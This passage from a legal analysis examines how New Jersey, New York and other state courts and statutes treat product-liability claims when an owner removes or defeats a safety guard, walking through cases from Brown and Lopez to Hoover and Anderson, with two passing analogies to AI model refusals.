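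Brown's expert, Bigelow, agreed that the heater was completely safe if people used it as designed, but said the safety mechanism was too easy to remove. It screwed on with an ordinary right-handed thread, which someone with no training in pipe fitting could undo. Bigelow proposed a left-handed thread, which would not take standard fittings, so anyone who removed the mechanism would have trouble connecting the gas without it. He put the extra cost at "a few pennies".

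Fox, an employee of the maker, disagreed about cost and availability. The company bought its safety valves from a large supplier, and he said none of them came with left-handed threads. Repairers would not stock such parts, so a householder with a broken valve would have to wait for an expensive replacement from the factory. This objection is substantial, because the thread that makes a valve easy to remove also makes it easy to replace. Making removal harder would have meant slower and more expensive repairs for owners who never tampered with the heater.

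The maker had also argued earlier that the employer connected the gas by slipping a rubber hose over the pipe. If so, the type of thread would have made no difference. The maker gave up this point for the appeal so that the court could decide the legal question.

#### What the maker could have expected

The trial judge had thought the removal of every safety device too extreme to foresee, but the Supreme Court held that a jury could find otherwise. Bigelow had testified that it was "common knowledge" in the gas industry that builders often used such heaters on construction sites and ran them beyond their limits. Fox had searched the company's files back to the 1950s and found no report of a similar alteration.

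Handler thought the empty files proved only that this maker had not known about such alterations. His test was whether a maker could reasonably have anticipated the alteration, given the general experience of the industry when the product was made. The files are weak evidence in any case, since few people who removed their safety valves would probably have written to the manufacturer about it.

The test excludes remote possibilities and dangers that only one particular maker foresaw. The second exclusion is odd, because a company that has watched its own customers defeat a safety feature has better warning than any industry survey could give it. A plaintiff with evidence like that in *Robinson* would presumably use it to prove what a reasonable maker could have anticipated, or sue in negligence.

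Handler directly rejected New York's rule. He reasoned that a change to a product matters to the maker's responsibility only if it affects safety, so it makes little sense to ignore foreseeability when the altered part is a safety feature. He added that tort law elsewhere holds people responsible for failing to foresee the deliberate and even criminal acts of others.

He thought the evidence on the balance of risk and utility seemed "strongly to favor defendant", given the trouble that special threads would cause, but he still thought a jury should decide the question.

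#### Schreiber's objection

Schreiber, joined by two other judges, agreed that Brown should lose but denied that the maker had owed him any duty to prevent the alteration. He argued that almost any human act is foreseeable and that somebody will always remove a safety device. Adding the word "objective" does not narrow the test much. The company had sold 50,000 of these heaters over twenty years and had no record of a complaint about removed safety devices. Schreiber asked why buyers in many states should pay more because of what one employer had done.

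This judge had wanted to award Cepeda damages without a second trial. He distinguished the two cases because the pelletizing machine could not do its ordinary work with the guard on, whereas the heater could warm a room with its safety device in place. He accepted that ease of removal might be a defect in an extreme case, such as a safety device that a small child could take off.

Schreiber's distinction is useful because a maker can check, before selling a product, whether normal work requires people to remove a guard. If it does, the maker can predict that some of them will leave it off. But the distinction does not cover every case. Bigelow's evidence was that misuse of these heaters was common even though ordinary room heating did not require it. A maker that knows its product is regularly used on building sites cannot sensibly design it only for living rooms. Handler's test takes account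 of that evidence, but it sends more cases to juries.

#### Why Brown lost

Brown had shown enough on foreseeability and design to reach a jury, but the majority ruled against him on causation. Bigelow had said that a different connection would have made the alteration "more difficult", but not that it would probably have prevented it. The employer had deliberately stripped the heater to run it beyond its safe capacity, and the misuse had gone on for perhaps fifteen years. Handler concluded that an unusual thread would not realistically have deterred such people, and that any defect was too remote from the fire to be its legal cause.

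Schreiber reached the same result more directly, by treating causation as a question of fact. He borrowed law professor Aaron Twerski's example of a kitchen blender that breaks when someone leaves a metal spoon in it. Even if the maker should have used stronger glass, the injured user has no claim if the stronger glass would have broken too.

Schreiber's and Handler's reasoning could lead to different results in a later case. On Schreiber's account, a plaintiff could supply the missing proof of causation, for example by testing how many people give up when they meet a left-handed thread. Handler relied on fairness and public policy as well as the facts, so a court following him might still excuse a maker if the misuse was deliberate and had gone on for years.

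Brown's failure of proof is easy to understand, but the same rule can make it hard to sue over the lack of a worthwhile safety feature if it would have deterred many people but not most. Suppose a left-handed thread would have stopped four in ten of the people who stripped these heaters. It might well be worth a few pennies per heater, yet every injured worker could lose in court, because each one's employer was more likely than not among the six in ten who would have carried on. Refusals in AI models raise the same difficulty, since a stronger refusal may turn away casual users while persistent users keep trying until something works.

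### What a plaintiff now has to prove

New Jersey passed a Products Liability Act in 1987, but it does not specifically address misuse, so the courts still use the rules from these cases. The Supreme Court of New Jersey organized those rules in *Jurado v. Western Gear Works* (1993). Alfonso Jurado had reached under a running collating machine to clear waste paper, lost his balance and caught his hand between a roller and a bar. His expert said a sheet-metal guard would have cost $40 to $50. The court ordered a new trial because the jury questions had confused what he used the machine for with how he used it. Collating paper was plainly a foreseeable purpose, but the jury also had to consider whether reaching under the machine while it ran was a foreseeable way of using it.

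The plaintiff must prove either that both were foreseeable or that there was no misuse. The jury then applies the risk-utility test and, if it finds the product defective, considers causation.

*Jurado* also contains a passage that is hard to reconcile with *Brown*. The court said that when a product is defective only because its maker failed to protect against a foreseeable misuse, finding the defect also establishes causation. It quoted Twerski, who argued that a maker cannot call a misuse the real cause when the safety device was required solely to prevent that misuse. Read literally, this would have helped Brown, whose only complaint was that the heater did not resist a foreseeable alteration.

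The two decisions are consistent if Twerski's argument is limited to devices that would have worked. A metal guard over Jurado's roller would almost certainly have kept his hand out, so once a jury decides that the machine should have had one, there is nothing left to dispute. With a thread that only makes removal harder, the main dispute is whether it would have worked. Twerski's blender example supports this reading.

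The New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction, *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), lets a plaintiff win even if someone has substantially altered the product. The plaintiff must show either that a typical maker could have foreseen the alteration or that the original defect was still a cause of the injury. Under the instruction, a third person's act does not relieve the maker of liability if it was reasonably foreseeable. The defect must also have been a "substantial factor" in the accident, and Brown lost on that requirement.

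The instructions also refer to a complete defence in the 1987 Act, which applies if, at the time of sale, no practical and technically feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. Under that wording, a maker could escape liability by showing that every feasible design would only have slowed down the person who defeated the safety feature. The defence would not have helped Cumberland, because a $30 interlock would have stopped the pelletizing machine without making it any worse at cutting plastic.

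## Lopez, Liriano and Hoover: when a removed guard does not protect the maker

New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected the *Robinson* rule. New York's highest court kept it, but over the next 34 years it let three injured people sue even though someone had removed a guard from the machine that hurt them. In *Lopez*, there was evidence that the maker had designed a forklift to work without its guard. In *Liriano*, the maker of a meat grinder had not put a warning on it against using it without the guard. In *Hoover*, an owner threw away a post hole digger's shield because the shield kept breaking.

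### Lopez: a forklift designed to work without its guard

On June 13, 1975, Pablo Lopez was using a forklift to lift a pallet of paper rolls off a stack in a warehouse when a roll fell on his head and left him quadriplegic. Clark Equipment had sold the forklift with an overhead guard to protect the driver from falling loads, but Lopez's employer, Mutual Paper, had removed it.

Mutual removed the guard because the forklift could not drive into trucks with it on. According to a dissenting judge in the first appeal of *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.*, Mutual had taken the guards off two of its eight forklifts and had a rule that those two were only for loading and unloading trucks. Lopez was driving one of them when the shipping clerk sent him to fetch the pallet from the stack. He had to raise the forks about 102 inches to reach it, which put the load above his head.

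In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, the trial judge relied on *Robinson* to dismiss every claim based on a forklift's missing guard. In 1985, a majority of the New York Appellate Division reinstated those claims because the guard came off easily and the forklift could do more without it. A jury could therefore find that driving without the guard was one of the forklift's intended purposes, and then decide whether the forklift was reasonably safe for that purpose.

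New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, agreed in a memorandum of a few sentences, *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986). It distinguished detaching a removable guard from cutting a hole in a safety gate. It also noted evidence that Clark had "purposefully manufactured" the forklift so that people could use it without the guard.

This exception is consistent with *Robinson*, under which courts judge a machine as it was when the maker sold it. If Clark designed the forklift to be driven with or without the guard, Mutual was using it as designed and had not altered it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a refusal that the developer lets its customers switch off.

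Lopez argued that Clark should have fitted an interlock to stop the forks from rising above the driver's head while the guard was off. The dissenting judge objected that this was a backup device in case somebody circumvented the guard. New Jersey had required such a device in *Cepeda*, but the judge found no New York decision that did. The judge conceded that Clark might have been liable if it had sold the forklift with no guard at all, since Clark could have foreseen that buyers would use the forklift near high stacks.

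The objection is strong when a maker intends its guard to stay on. But if Clark meant this guard to come off for some jobs, it could predict that drivers would sometimes return to the warehouse without it. The interlock would probably not have interfered with work inside the trucks, because the low roof already keeps the forks below the driver's head.

### How courts have limited the exception

People can remove almost any guard with enough effort, so a broad reading of *Lopez* would leave makers little protection under *Robinson*. Courts have avoided this by asking whether the maker intended people to use the product without the guard.

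In the New York Appellate Division's *Darsan v. Guncalito Corp* (1989), somebody had forced off the three heavy rivets that held the guard on a meat grinder. The judges concluded that the maker had not designed the grinder for unguarded use. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, Calabresi (1998) describes another failed claim, in which removing the guard meant loosening seventeen bolts in four wrench procedures. He also notes the difficulty that Clark's guard was apparently bolted on too. The cases make more sense if the effort of removal is only evidence of what the maker intended, because a designer who expects users to take a part off regularly is unlikely to hold it on with seventeen bolts.

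Plaintiffs do better when the product's ordinary use involves removing the guard. Calabresi cites a case in which a lawnmower's owner had to take off the chute deflector to attach the grass catcher. A jury found that the maker had designed the mower to allow this, and the appeals court upheld the finding. In *Tuesca v. Rando Machine Corp* (1996), New York's Appellate Division also found evidence of the maker's purpose comparable to that in *Lopez*.

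Some later courts have described the exception as covering products made to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature, including the New York Appellate Division in *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Mach. Co., Inc* (2005). That case needed a trial partly because the maker might have carried out or authorized the alteration itself. "Encourage" could in theory cover a guard so awkward that users are bound to remove it, but the courts have not read the word that broadly.

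The same wording appears in the New York Appellate Division's *Pichardo v C.S. Brown Co., Inc* (2006), in which a repairer had reassembled a snowblower incorrectly. The plaintiffs said the maker should have used bolts of two different diameters so that nobody could mix them up. The court rejected this argument before trial, partly because the manual showed clearly which bolts went where. Handler would have let a jury decide the merits of a similar proposal, the left-handed thread in *Brown*.

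New York's judges also disagree about whether a product can be defective because it lacks an interlock. The state's Appellate Division has four regional departments. The Second Department has repeatedly rejected such claims, including in *Patino v. Lockformer Co* (2003), where it also refused to apply the *Lopez* exception. The First Department, which covers Manhattan, reached the opposite conclusion in *Vasquez v Ridge Tool Pattern Co* (2022).

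Teofanes Cruz Vasquez was cutting wood flooring with a hand-held router when it hit a knot, kicked back and severed his left thumb. The First Department examined the two older decisions behind the Second Department's rule and found that neither had rejected interlock claims. It let his claim proceed against Home Depot, which had pointed to gaps in his evidence but had not shown that the design was safe. A plaintiff's chances with an interlock claim may therefore depend on where in New York the case is heard.

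### Liriano: a grinder with no warning about its guard

In September 1993, Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant, lost his right hand and lower forearm when a meat grinder caught his hand. He had worked in a supermarket's meat department for a week, and nobody had taught him how to use the grinder. Hobart had sold it in 1961 with a guard that kept hands away from the grinding mechanism, but someone removed the guard while Liriano's employer, Super Associated, owned the machine.

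In 1961, Hobart sold the grinder that later injured Liriano, with no warning about removing its guard. It then learned that many buyers were removing the guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings about this on its grinders.

The federal trial judge dismissed Liriano's design claims but let his failure-to-warn claim go to a jury, which found for him. Hobart and Super appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, which had to apply the state's law. Because the state's intermediate courts had disagreed about warnings, the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court whether a duty to warn could still exist when *Robinson* barred the design claim.

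In *Liriano*, the New York Court of Appeals held that a maker could be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using a machine without its guard, even if *Robinson* barred a design claim. The court explained that *Robinson* had made foreseeability irrelevant only to design, and that the reasons for not requiring makers to design against later alterations are weaker or absent for warnings.

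A label costs much less than a machine that nobody can alter, which supports this conclusion. As Calabresi noted, a 1984 New York decision held that a maker may have to warn of dangers it learns about after a sale. A maker that discovers its customers are removing guards can't redesign the machines it has already sold, but it can sometimes warn people.

Calabresi also described *Miller v. Anetsberger Bros* (1986), a case about a pizza-dough roller. Workers found it convenient to clean the rollers while they were turning, and the safety switch was easy to disable. The trial judge told the jurors that they had to find the design not defective if employees had disabled the switch on purpose. But the jurors could consider how easy the switch was to disable when deciding whether the maker should have warned people. They found that the design was not defective but the warnings were inadequate,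 and the appeals court upheld the verdict. A maker may therefore have to warn that a safety feature is easy to defeat even where it has no duty to make it harder to defeat.

#### What the warning was supposed to achieve

Hobart argued that it did not need to warn of an obvious danger. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, decided in 1999 after the state court had replied, the Second Circuit accepted that most people know meat grinders are dangerous. But it reasoned that people can also learn from a warning that there is a safer way to do the same thing.

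They compared two road signs. One warns of a steep grade, which drivers may be able to see for themselves. The other tells them to follow a detour that avoids it, which is useful however obvious the hill is. In the same way, a worker who knows that a grinder can take off a hand may not know that:

- a guard can reduce the risk
- the manufacturer supplies one with the grinder
- nobody should use the grinder without it

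A jury could find that enough workers lacked this information, and that a label was cheap enough, for a reasonable maker to provide one.

Judge Newman agreed with the result but saw a weakness in the comparison. A driver can take the detour, but a supermarket employee may not be able to insist on a machine with a guard. This is a serious problem for a 17-year-old in his first week. A label could still have helped by reminding his supervisors or co-workers that the grinder was missing its guard.

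Hobart also argued that Liriano had not shown that a warning would have changed anything. The judges answered that when conduct is negligent because it tends to cause a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, the court can infer that the negligence caused it. The defendant then has to produce evidence that it did not. Their example was an old case in which a buggy without lights collided with a car after dark.

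The inference is weaker for a warning than for lights, because a warning works only if someone reads it and acts on it. Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran, a partner in a law firm, criticized the decision in a *Brooklyn Law Review* article (1999) and pointed out that Liriano could not read English. According to the parties' briefs, the grinder had once carried a label telling users to keep their fingers out and push the meat in with a stick, but the label had disappeared before the accident. A picture could have solved the language problem, but it too would have had to stay on the machine for more than thirty years.

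#### How fault was divided

The first jury assigned 5 percent of the liability to Hobart, 95 percent to Super and none to Liriano. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to find Liriano blameless and held a second trial only on his share, which the jury set at one third. If Hobart and Super divide the rest in the original proportions, Hobart bears about $3.33 of every $100 of loss, Super $63.33 and Liriano $33.33.

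Hobart's small share mattered in practice because Super was in the case only as a party Hobart had brought in. Without the finding against Hobart, Super would have escaped liability, as Plastic Jewel did in *Robinson*. Instead, Super remained answerable for the largest share.

Newman also acknowledged an odd incentive. A company might be liable for failing to warn about a guard that someone had removed, yet avoid liability if it had never fitted one. He doubted that grinder makers would stop fitting guards for this reason, since a warning label is a cheap way to avoid liability and makers may not want their machines to cut off hands. The concern is also weaker where the law requires a guard or where leaving it out would be a design defect.

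### Hoover: a shield that kept breaking

In October 2004, 16-year-old Jessica Bowers was helping her stepfather, Gary Hoover, dig holes for a backyard fence. They had borrowed a post hole digger, which uses a tractor's engine to turn a large drill called an auger. She steadied the gearbox while he operated the machine from the tractor seat. Her jacket caught on a nut and bolt sticking out of the spinning driveline, which pulled her in and severed her right arm above the elbow.

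A bell-shaped plastic shield had originally covered the nut and bolt. According to Abdus-Salaam, the digger's owner, a grape farmer named Peter Smith, drilled 1,000 to 2,000 post holes a year with it. For the posts at the ends of his rows, 5 to 10 percent of the total, he drilled at an angle and drove the whole auger and part of the gearbox into the ground, so the shield hit the soil. The manual told users not to submerge the auger that far because of overloading, but did not mention damage to the shield.

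The shield began to break off after two or three years. The farmer reattached it with larger and larger washers, and after about four years of use he threw it away. A new one cost $40 and took half an hour at most to install, but he expected that one to break too.

#### What the companies tested

SMC built the digger for CNH, which distributed it. CNH's prototype had a metal shield. SMC switched to plastic because CNH's service department reported that metal could damage other parts of the digger, but it never tested whether this was true.

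The plastic shield was not damaged in SMC's field tests. Kermit Hillman, one of the engineers who supervised the tests, testified that the shield occasionally touched the ground. Another said he never saw this but admitted it was possible. SMC did not test how many such contacts the shield could survive, did no other durability testing on it, and did not ask GKN, which made the shield, what tests GKN had done.

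GKN had done two tests on the shield. In one, it froze the shield and hit it once with a weight. In the other, it pushed once on the side with 270 pounds of force. Neither test involved contact with the ground or the repeated knocks that wore out the farmer's shield.

Bowers's expert, Thomas Berry, proposed a steel shield that would last as long as the digger, or a built-in guard that the digger would not run without. He also said a smooth collar could replace the protruding nut and bolt. In his opinion, none of these changes would have made the digger less useful or much more expensive.

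#### The verdict in dollars

The farmer, SMC and GKN settled on the third day of the trial, which continued against CNH and the dealer, Niagara. The jury awarded Bowers $8,811,587.29 and divided responsibility as follows:

| Party | Role | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CNH | Distributor | 35% | $3,084,056 |
| SMC | Manufacturer | 30% | $2,643,476 |
| Peter Smith | Owner who discarded the shield | 30% | $2,643,476 |
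| Gary Hoover | Stepfather who operated the digger | 3% | $264,348 |
| Niagara | Dealer | 2% | $176,232 |

The three companies' shares total 67 percent, or about $5.9 million. These figures show how the jury divided the blame, not what each party finally paid, because SMC and the farmer had already settled.

#### Discarding a bad guard and bypassing a good one

In *Hoover v. New Holland North America, Inc.* (2014), CNH and Niagara argued that *Robinson* should have ended the case before trial. At oral argument in the New York Court of Appeals, their lawyer, Paul Jones, said the substantial modification was removing the shield and not replacing it. Judge Graffeo asked why a safety device that wears out should count as modified. Jones replied that it had worked when new and that nothing lasts forever, but he conceded that drilling at an angle was foreseeable.

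The court ruled for Bowers. Abdus-Salaam reasoned that *Robinson* protects a maker when someone modifies a sound safety feature, as Plastic Jewel did by cutting a hole in a working gate. The farmer, by contrast, had removed a shield that no longer protected anyone, and there was evidence that its design had caused it to break. A plaintiff can therefore defeat the defence by showing that the safety feature was already defective when the maker sold the product.

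Abdus-Salaam called the failure to buy a new shield the "closer question". Owners have to maintain their machines, but they should not have to keep replacing a defective part, even a cheap one. Otherwise makers would have less reason to design guards that work. The companies might have had a stronger case if they had shown that the shield was well designed but would predictably wear out. Two of CNH's own engineers undermined that argument by testifying that a shield should last as long as the machine unless someone abuses it.

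Bowers's lawyer wanted juries to be free to find that a guard should last for the life of the product. Graffeo called this "awfully broad", since many power tools have plastic guards, and the court did not adopt it as a general requirement. The court requires a guard to hold up reasonably well in foreseeable use. The missing tests therefore matter, because SMC knew the shield could hit the ground and had no idea how long it would last if it did.

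#### Judge Smith's dissent

Judge Smith thought *Robinson* plainly applied. Both sides agreed that an intact shield would have prevented the accident, so in the simplest sense the digger was safe when sold. The farmer had ignored warnings on the machine not to run it without its shield. Smith considered the designers' choices honest mistakes at worst, and suggested that the jury had blamed the companies because they had more money.

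His main legal objection was that *Robinson* "would be meaningless" if it protected only makers that were not negligent. A maker whose design was reasonable would win a design case even without that defence.

This is a good argument, but the defence still limits what counts as a defect. Under *Robinson*, a sound guard is not defective merely because an owner can remove it. The defence would no longer set that limit if courts treated ease of removal as a flaw in the guard. *Hoover* comes close to allowing this, because Abdus-Salaam cited both of Berry's alternatives without distinguishing them: a steel shield that would have lasted longer, and a built-in guard that would have stopped people from running the digger unguarded. Bowers did not need the built-in guard to win, since the farmer would have had no reason to take off a shield that survived contact with the ground.

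The court also held that the jury could have based its verdict on the nut and bolt alone. Jones had objected that every guard covers something dangerous, and the closing mould in *Robinson* is an example. But the mould had to close to make beads, whereas the digger would have worked just as well with a smooth collar.

Smith was right that the farmer behaved badly, and the jury held him responsible for more than $2.6 million. But his carelessness does not excuse the companies for selling a shield without finding out whether it could survive ordinary digging.

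### The Robinson rule since Hoover

Makers still win when someone defeats a working safety feature. In 2020, New York courts applied the defence to a meat mixer after someone had disabled its magnetic interlock following the sale, and the maker won without a trial.

In the Second Circuit's *Khusenov v. Prokraft Inc* (2024), the plaintiff argued all three exceptions and lost. Butchers at a meat store thought the guard on their meat grinder slowed them down. Another employee failed to knock it off with a hammer, then spent 10 to 15 minutes cutting it off with an angle grinder. Isojon Khusenov, an apprentice, later caught his sleeve in the machine and lost his right arm below the elbow.

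Khusenov's expert wanted to testify that users would probably remove the guard to reach the grinder's advertised processing speeds. That might have been evidence that the seller encouraged unguarded use, but the trial judge excluded the opinion because the expert had not measured how fast the grinder worked. The expert also agreed that the guard would have kept an adult's hand out, which defeated the argument based on *Hoover*. The warning claim failed because Khusenov admitted knowing that the grinder could cut off his fingers. Under the reasoning in *Liriano*, he might still have needed to be told that a guard existed, but this grinder had a label against running it without the guard. The decision is not binding precedent.

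*Hoover* helps plaintiffs most when a maker cannot prove that its product was safe to begin with. In *Arcangeli v Global Indus., Inc* (2025), a case before the New York Appellate Division, a farmer had died after becoming entangled in a second-hand grain auger with a missing guard. The guard was in place when the previous owners bought the auger. The maker's successor sought summary judgment on the ground that the auger had been modified, but its expert had not established that the auger met industry standards when it was made. The court reinstated the design claims without considering whether the plaintiff's own evidence was sufficient. It also sent the warning claim to trial, because the plaintiff's expert considered the labels inadequate.

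## Disabled interlocks in four other states, and the statutes on altered products

Some makers fit more than one safety device, so that somebody has to defeat two or three before anyone can get hurt. The extra device can help the maker in court because it makes the machine safer as sold, but it can also count against the maker, because a company that puts an interlock behind a guard presumably expected people to open or remove the guard. Courts applying the law of Missouri, Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Arizona have reached different results in such cases.

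### Jones: a printing press without its guard or interlock

Jennifer Jones ran a small printing press at a shop called Business Cards Tomorrow. Wheels at the end of the press pushed out each printed sheet, and the operator had to reposition the wheels for every job so they did not smear the wet ink. As Judge Fagg explains in the Eighth Circuit's *Jones v. Ryobi, Ltd* (1994), the press came with a plastic guard over the moving parts and an interlock that shut it off if anyone opened the guard. Someone had removed the guard and disabled the interlock, but Jones could not show who. This saved the few seconds it took to stop and restart the press for each adjustment, and was common in the printing industry.

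Jones knew that the guard was missing and the moving parts were dangerous. But her supervisor pressured her to adjust the wheels while the press was running, and she feared losing her job if she stopped it. One day a noise startled her while she was adjusting the wheels, and the press crushed her left hand.

The trial judge ended the case after hearing Jones's evidence, because the danger was obvious. The appeals court upheld the result by two votes to one, but for a different reason. Foreseeability does not matter under Missouri's rule on altered products, so the court had only to decide whether the press was safe originally. Fagg held that it was, because it would not run without its guard. Some witnesses had said that such presses worked satisfactorily with their safety features in place. Jones's expert called the design unsafe, but Fagg gave this opinion no weight because it relied on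 printers' habit of disabling the features. The distributor's service representative had told the shop's owner several times to replace the guard, and the owner had ignored the advice.

Judge Heaney accepted the Missouri rule but thought a jury could find that the press was unsafe as sold. A representative of ITEK, a former distributor, testified that nearly 98 percent of the machines he came across were missing their covers. He had in effect told operators to remove them, because humidity trapped under the plastic spoiled the ink. Jones's expert said that the guard broke easily and that the design practically required operators to adjust the wheels while the press was running. He proposed putting adjustment handles on the outside of the press. He also testified that the interlock was wired backwards and was not "fail-safe". A fail-safe interlock stops the machine when the interlock itself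 fails, so an operator may have been able to defeat this one just by disconnecting it.

Heaney has the better argument. A court can learn little about a press from one impatient employer, but if nearly every owner removes the same guard, the guard probably interferes with the work. Fagg did not discuss the humidity problem, which gave owners a reason other than haste to remove it. Foreseeability could not help Jones in Missouri, but evidence that owners commonly removed the guard was also relevant to whether the guard was any good.

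### Davis: hand controls that came in a separate package

Kimberly Davis worked at a plant that made hamburger patties for McDonald's. The blenders there came with two valves that the operator had to hold, one with each hand. If the operator let go of either one, a door closed off the blades. The makers, Bepex and its owner Berwind, shipped these controls separately, and the blenders could run without them. Davis's employer removed the controls soon after installing the system so that one worker could run two blenders.

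On July 16, 1985, meat piled up outside a blender's discharge doors. Davis pressed the stop button and about ten seconds later reached over to clear the meat. The blades were still turning and cut off three of her fingers. She conceded that the accident would not have happened with the hand controls in place.

The plaintiff in *Davis v. Berwind Corp* (1997) claimed only that the blender's makers should have warned her that the blades kept turning after the power went off. The blender had a label reading "DANGER, KEEP FINGERS OUT OF DOOR OPENINGS", and the manual told owners not to remove the controls. A jury awarded her $400,000, but an intermediate court took the award away, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld that ruling three to two.

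Justice Zappala reasoned that the danger was having a hand near the blades at all, that the label warned of this, and that the law presumes people obey warnings. He also held that removing the controls was a substantial change that relieved the makers of liability. Pennsylvania courts consider whether a maker could have foreseen such a change, and Davis argued that a maker would not write "do not remove" in a manual unless it expected removal. Zappala replied that this "defies common sense", because any warning would then be evidence that the maker expected people to ignore it.

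That is a reasonable worry, because a rule that punished makers for giving warnings would discourage warnings. But Justice Cappy's dissent cites evidence beyond the manual's wording. The makers' engineer had testified that concern about tampering prompted the warning, and their product engineering manager thought a label about the blades would be appropriate. Justice Newman added that the makers had neither attached the controls permanently nor designed the blender to stop working without them. This would have been a good argument in a design case, but Davis had not brought one, so the decision is weak authority on how hard an interlock should be to remove.

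### Germann: three safety devices and no label

A similar warning claim succeeded in Minnesota, against the maker of a machine with three safety devices. Dan Germann operated a hydraulic press that cut paper into envelopes. One table slid under another, and Judge Wozniak, in the Court of Appeals of Minnesota's *Germann v. FL Smithe Mach. Co* (1986), lists what was supposed to keep a leg out of the gap:

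- a guard bar, bolted on in two places, that physically blocked the way
- a "breaker bar" that stopped the press and opened up a safe distance between the tables if anything pushed against it
- a panic button that stopped the press

On July 21, 1982, none of the press's safety devices worked. The wires to the breaker bar and the panic button were disconnected, and the guard bar hung from one bolt, as it had for months. The tables caught Germann's left leg below the knee. His leg hit the breaker bar and co-workers kept pushing the panic button, but the tables kept closing until someone unplugged the machine. The next day the maintenance foreman reattached the wires and the guard bar, and the press worked perfectly.

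It is unclear how the guard bar came loose. The press's vibration may have shaken out a bolt, or the maintenance crew may have removed the bar and not reattached it properly. Germann had never known that the press was supposed to have one. Smithe, the manufacturer, had put no label about the bar on the machine and mentioned it in the manuals only in a parts list. The jury found the design sound but the warnings inadequate, and divided the $100,000 award equally between Smithe and the employer.

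Smithe appealed again, relying on a 1967 decision that the maker of a laundry machine had no duty to warn about poor maintenance. That machine had torn off a high school student's arm after its lid lock broke. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Germann v. F.L. Smithe Machine Co.* (1986), Justice Kelley distinguished the two machines by how their safety devices were fitted. The laundry machine's maker had installed the lid lock itself, in a way that made tampering or disrepair only a remote possibility. Smithe left its customer to bolt on the guard bar, and the customer had to unbolt it whenever the press needed servicing. Kelley thought it "almost inevitable" that the bar would come off, and foreseeable that someone would fail to reattach it, so Smithe had a duty to warn operators.

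The makers of Davis's blender had also left their customer to attach the safety device, but Zappala did not consider this decisive. The two results are easier to reconcile by comparing the warnings. The blender's makers had told owners to keep the controls on and operators to keep their fingers out, but Smithe never explained what the guard bar was for. The Court of Appeals of Minnesota reasoned that a label could have alerted Germann to the bar and reminded the maintenance crew to check it.

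### Anderson: an interlock that gave workers a reason to remove a guard

Patrick Anderson lost an arm in Arizona to a machine with an interlock on its safety doors. The machine would still run after someone had unscrewed the guards attached to those doors. A sensitive safety feature can give people a reason to remove another one, and the interlock was partly why someone removed these guards. Workers clearing out waste plastic wanted more room so they wouldn't jar the doors and stop the machine.

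The trial judge had set aside the verdict for Anderson. Judge Thompson, dissenting on appeal, cited the New York, Missouri and Pennsylvania decisions in support of the manufacturer, Nissei. Berch distinguished each of them. Missouri law, unlike Arizona's, ignores foreseeability. *Davis* was about warnings, and the intermediate court in that case had accepted that manufacturers are liable for foreseeable changes. The gate in *Robinson* was sound when sold, whereas Nissei's guards fell short of industry standards.

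Berch also argued that Anderson's employer removed the guards to make the machine work adequately, not just to raise output as in *Robinson*. This argument is less convincing as stated, because the bead factory also cut its gate to do a job that the machine could not otherwise do. The cases differ because the bead factory's problem came from its own unusual product, while the problem Anderson's employer faced came from Nissei's design. An expert testified that the machine dripped plastic because it combined the functions of two machines, and that the manual did not explain how to get the plastic out.

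Thompson compared stopping the machine for cleaning to stopping a car for petrol, which does not mean that the car fails to function. The comparison is weak because the machine needed cleaning every fifteen minutes and could then take up to two hours to restart. But Thompson also noted that the stick usually worked without stopping the machine.

The judges also disagreed about what Nissei knew. The employer's engineer had seen guards missing from other machines, and Berch thought the jury could infer that Nissei knew such removals occurred. Thompson answered that Nissei had no information about this machine until after the accident. The disagreement has limited importance in Arizona, where the test is what was foreseeable.

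Nissei had asked the trial judge to tell jurors that a maker need not design a "foolproof product". Berch found this unnecessary because it was already implied by the standard instruction, which required jurors to weigh the design's harms against its benefits. Nissei therefore lost under a rule that did not require a tamper-proof machine.

### Two statutes on altered products

Anderson's case depended partly on a statute. Under the Arizona Legislature's *2010 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2010), a maker has a defence if it proves that someone else's alteration caused the accident and that the alteration was "not reasonably foreseeable". Other states have their own rules, and North Carolina's are very different from Michigan's.

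#### North Carolina

Section 99B-3, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Alteration or modification of product* (1979), protects a maker from liability if "a proximate cause" of the injury was an alteration that someone else made after the sale. The only exceptions are for alterations that followed the maker's instructions or had its "express consent". The statute does not require the alteration to have been unforeseeable. Because the alteration need only be "a" cause, a maker can escape liability even when its own bad design was another cause.

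In *Stark ex rel. Jacobsen v. Ford Motor Co* (2012), five-year-old Cheyenne Stark was paralysed when her family's Ford Taurus hit the concrete base of a light pole at 26 miles an hour. The jury found that Ford had designed her seat belt unreasonably, but also that a modification had contributed to her injuries. Ford's evidence was that the shoulder strap had been behind her back. Because of the modification, Ford owed her nothing. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held that the defence for altered products applied even though her father was not a party to the case, and that the jury could conclude he had moved the strap. Justice Hudson disagreed about the evidence against the father and thought a child of five could not legally "modify" a car.

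The statute covers the Taurus case, even though nobody had cut or removed anything in the car, because it defines an alteration to include a change in a product's "use" from the one its maker intended. New York courts treat misuse separately from alteration and ask whether the misuse was foreseeable.

Foreseeability does play one part in the North Carolina defence, and it helps the maker. The trial judge told the jurors that a proximate cause is one that a prudent person could have foreseen would probably lead to such an injury. The more obviously dangerous the alteration, the more easily the maker can meet that requirement.

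#### Michigan

Under Michigan's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, as amended in 1995, a maker is not liable for harm caused by an alteration "unless the alteration was reasonably foreseeable". The act expressly defines alteration to include removing a safety feature. A judge decides whether the alteration was foreseeable, whereas in Arizona a jury normally does. A separate provision bars claims by anyone who knew that using the product was unreasonably risky and voluntarily took that risk, although makers must still use reasonable care in production.

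In *Iliades v Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2018), the Michigan Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". The case was about misuse, but the state's provision on alteration uses the same wording. Justice Zahra held that a misuse is reasonably foreseeable if the maker knew, or should have known, of that particular misuse when it made the product. Common practice or the nature of the product can show this.

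The table applies both statutes to the four accidents. None of these cases arose in either state, so the results are predictions.

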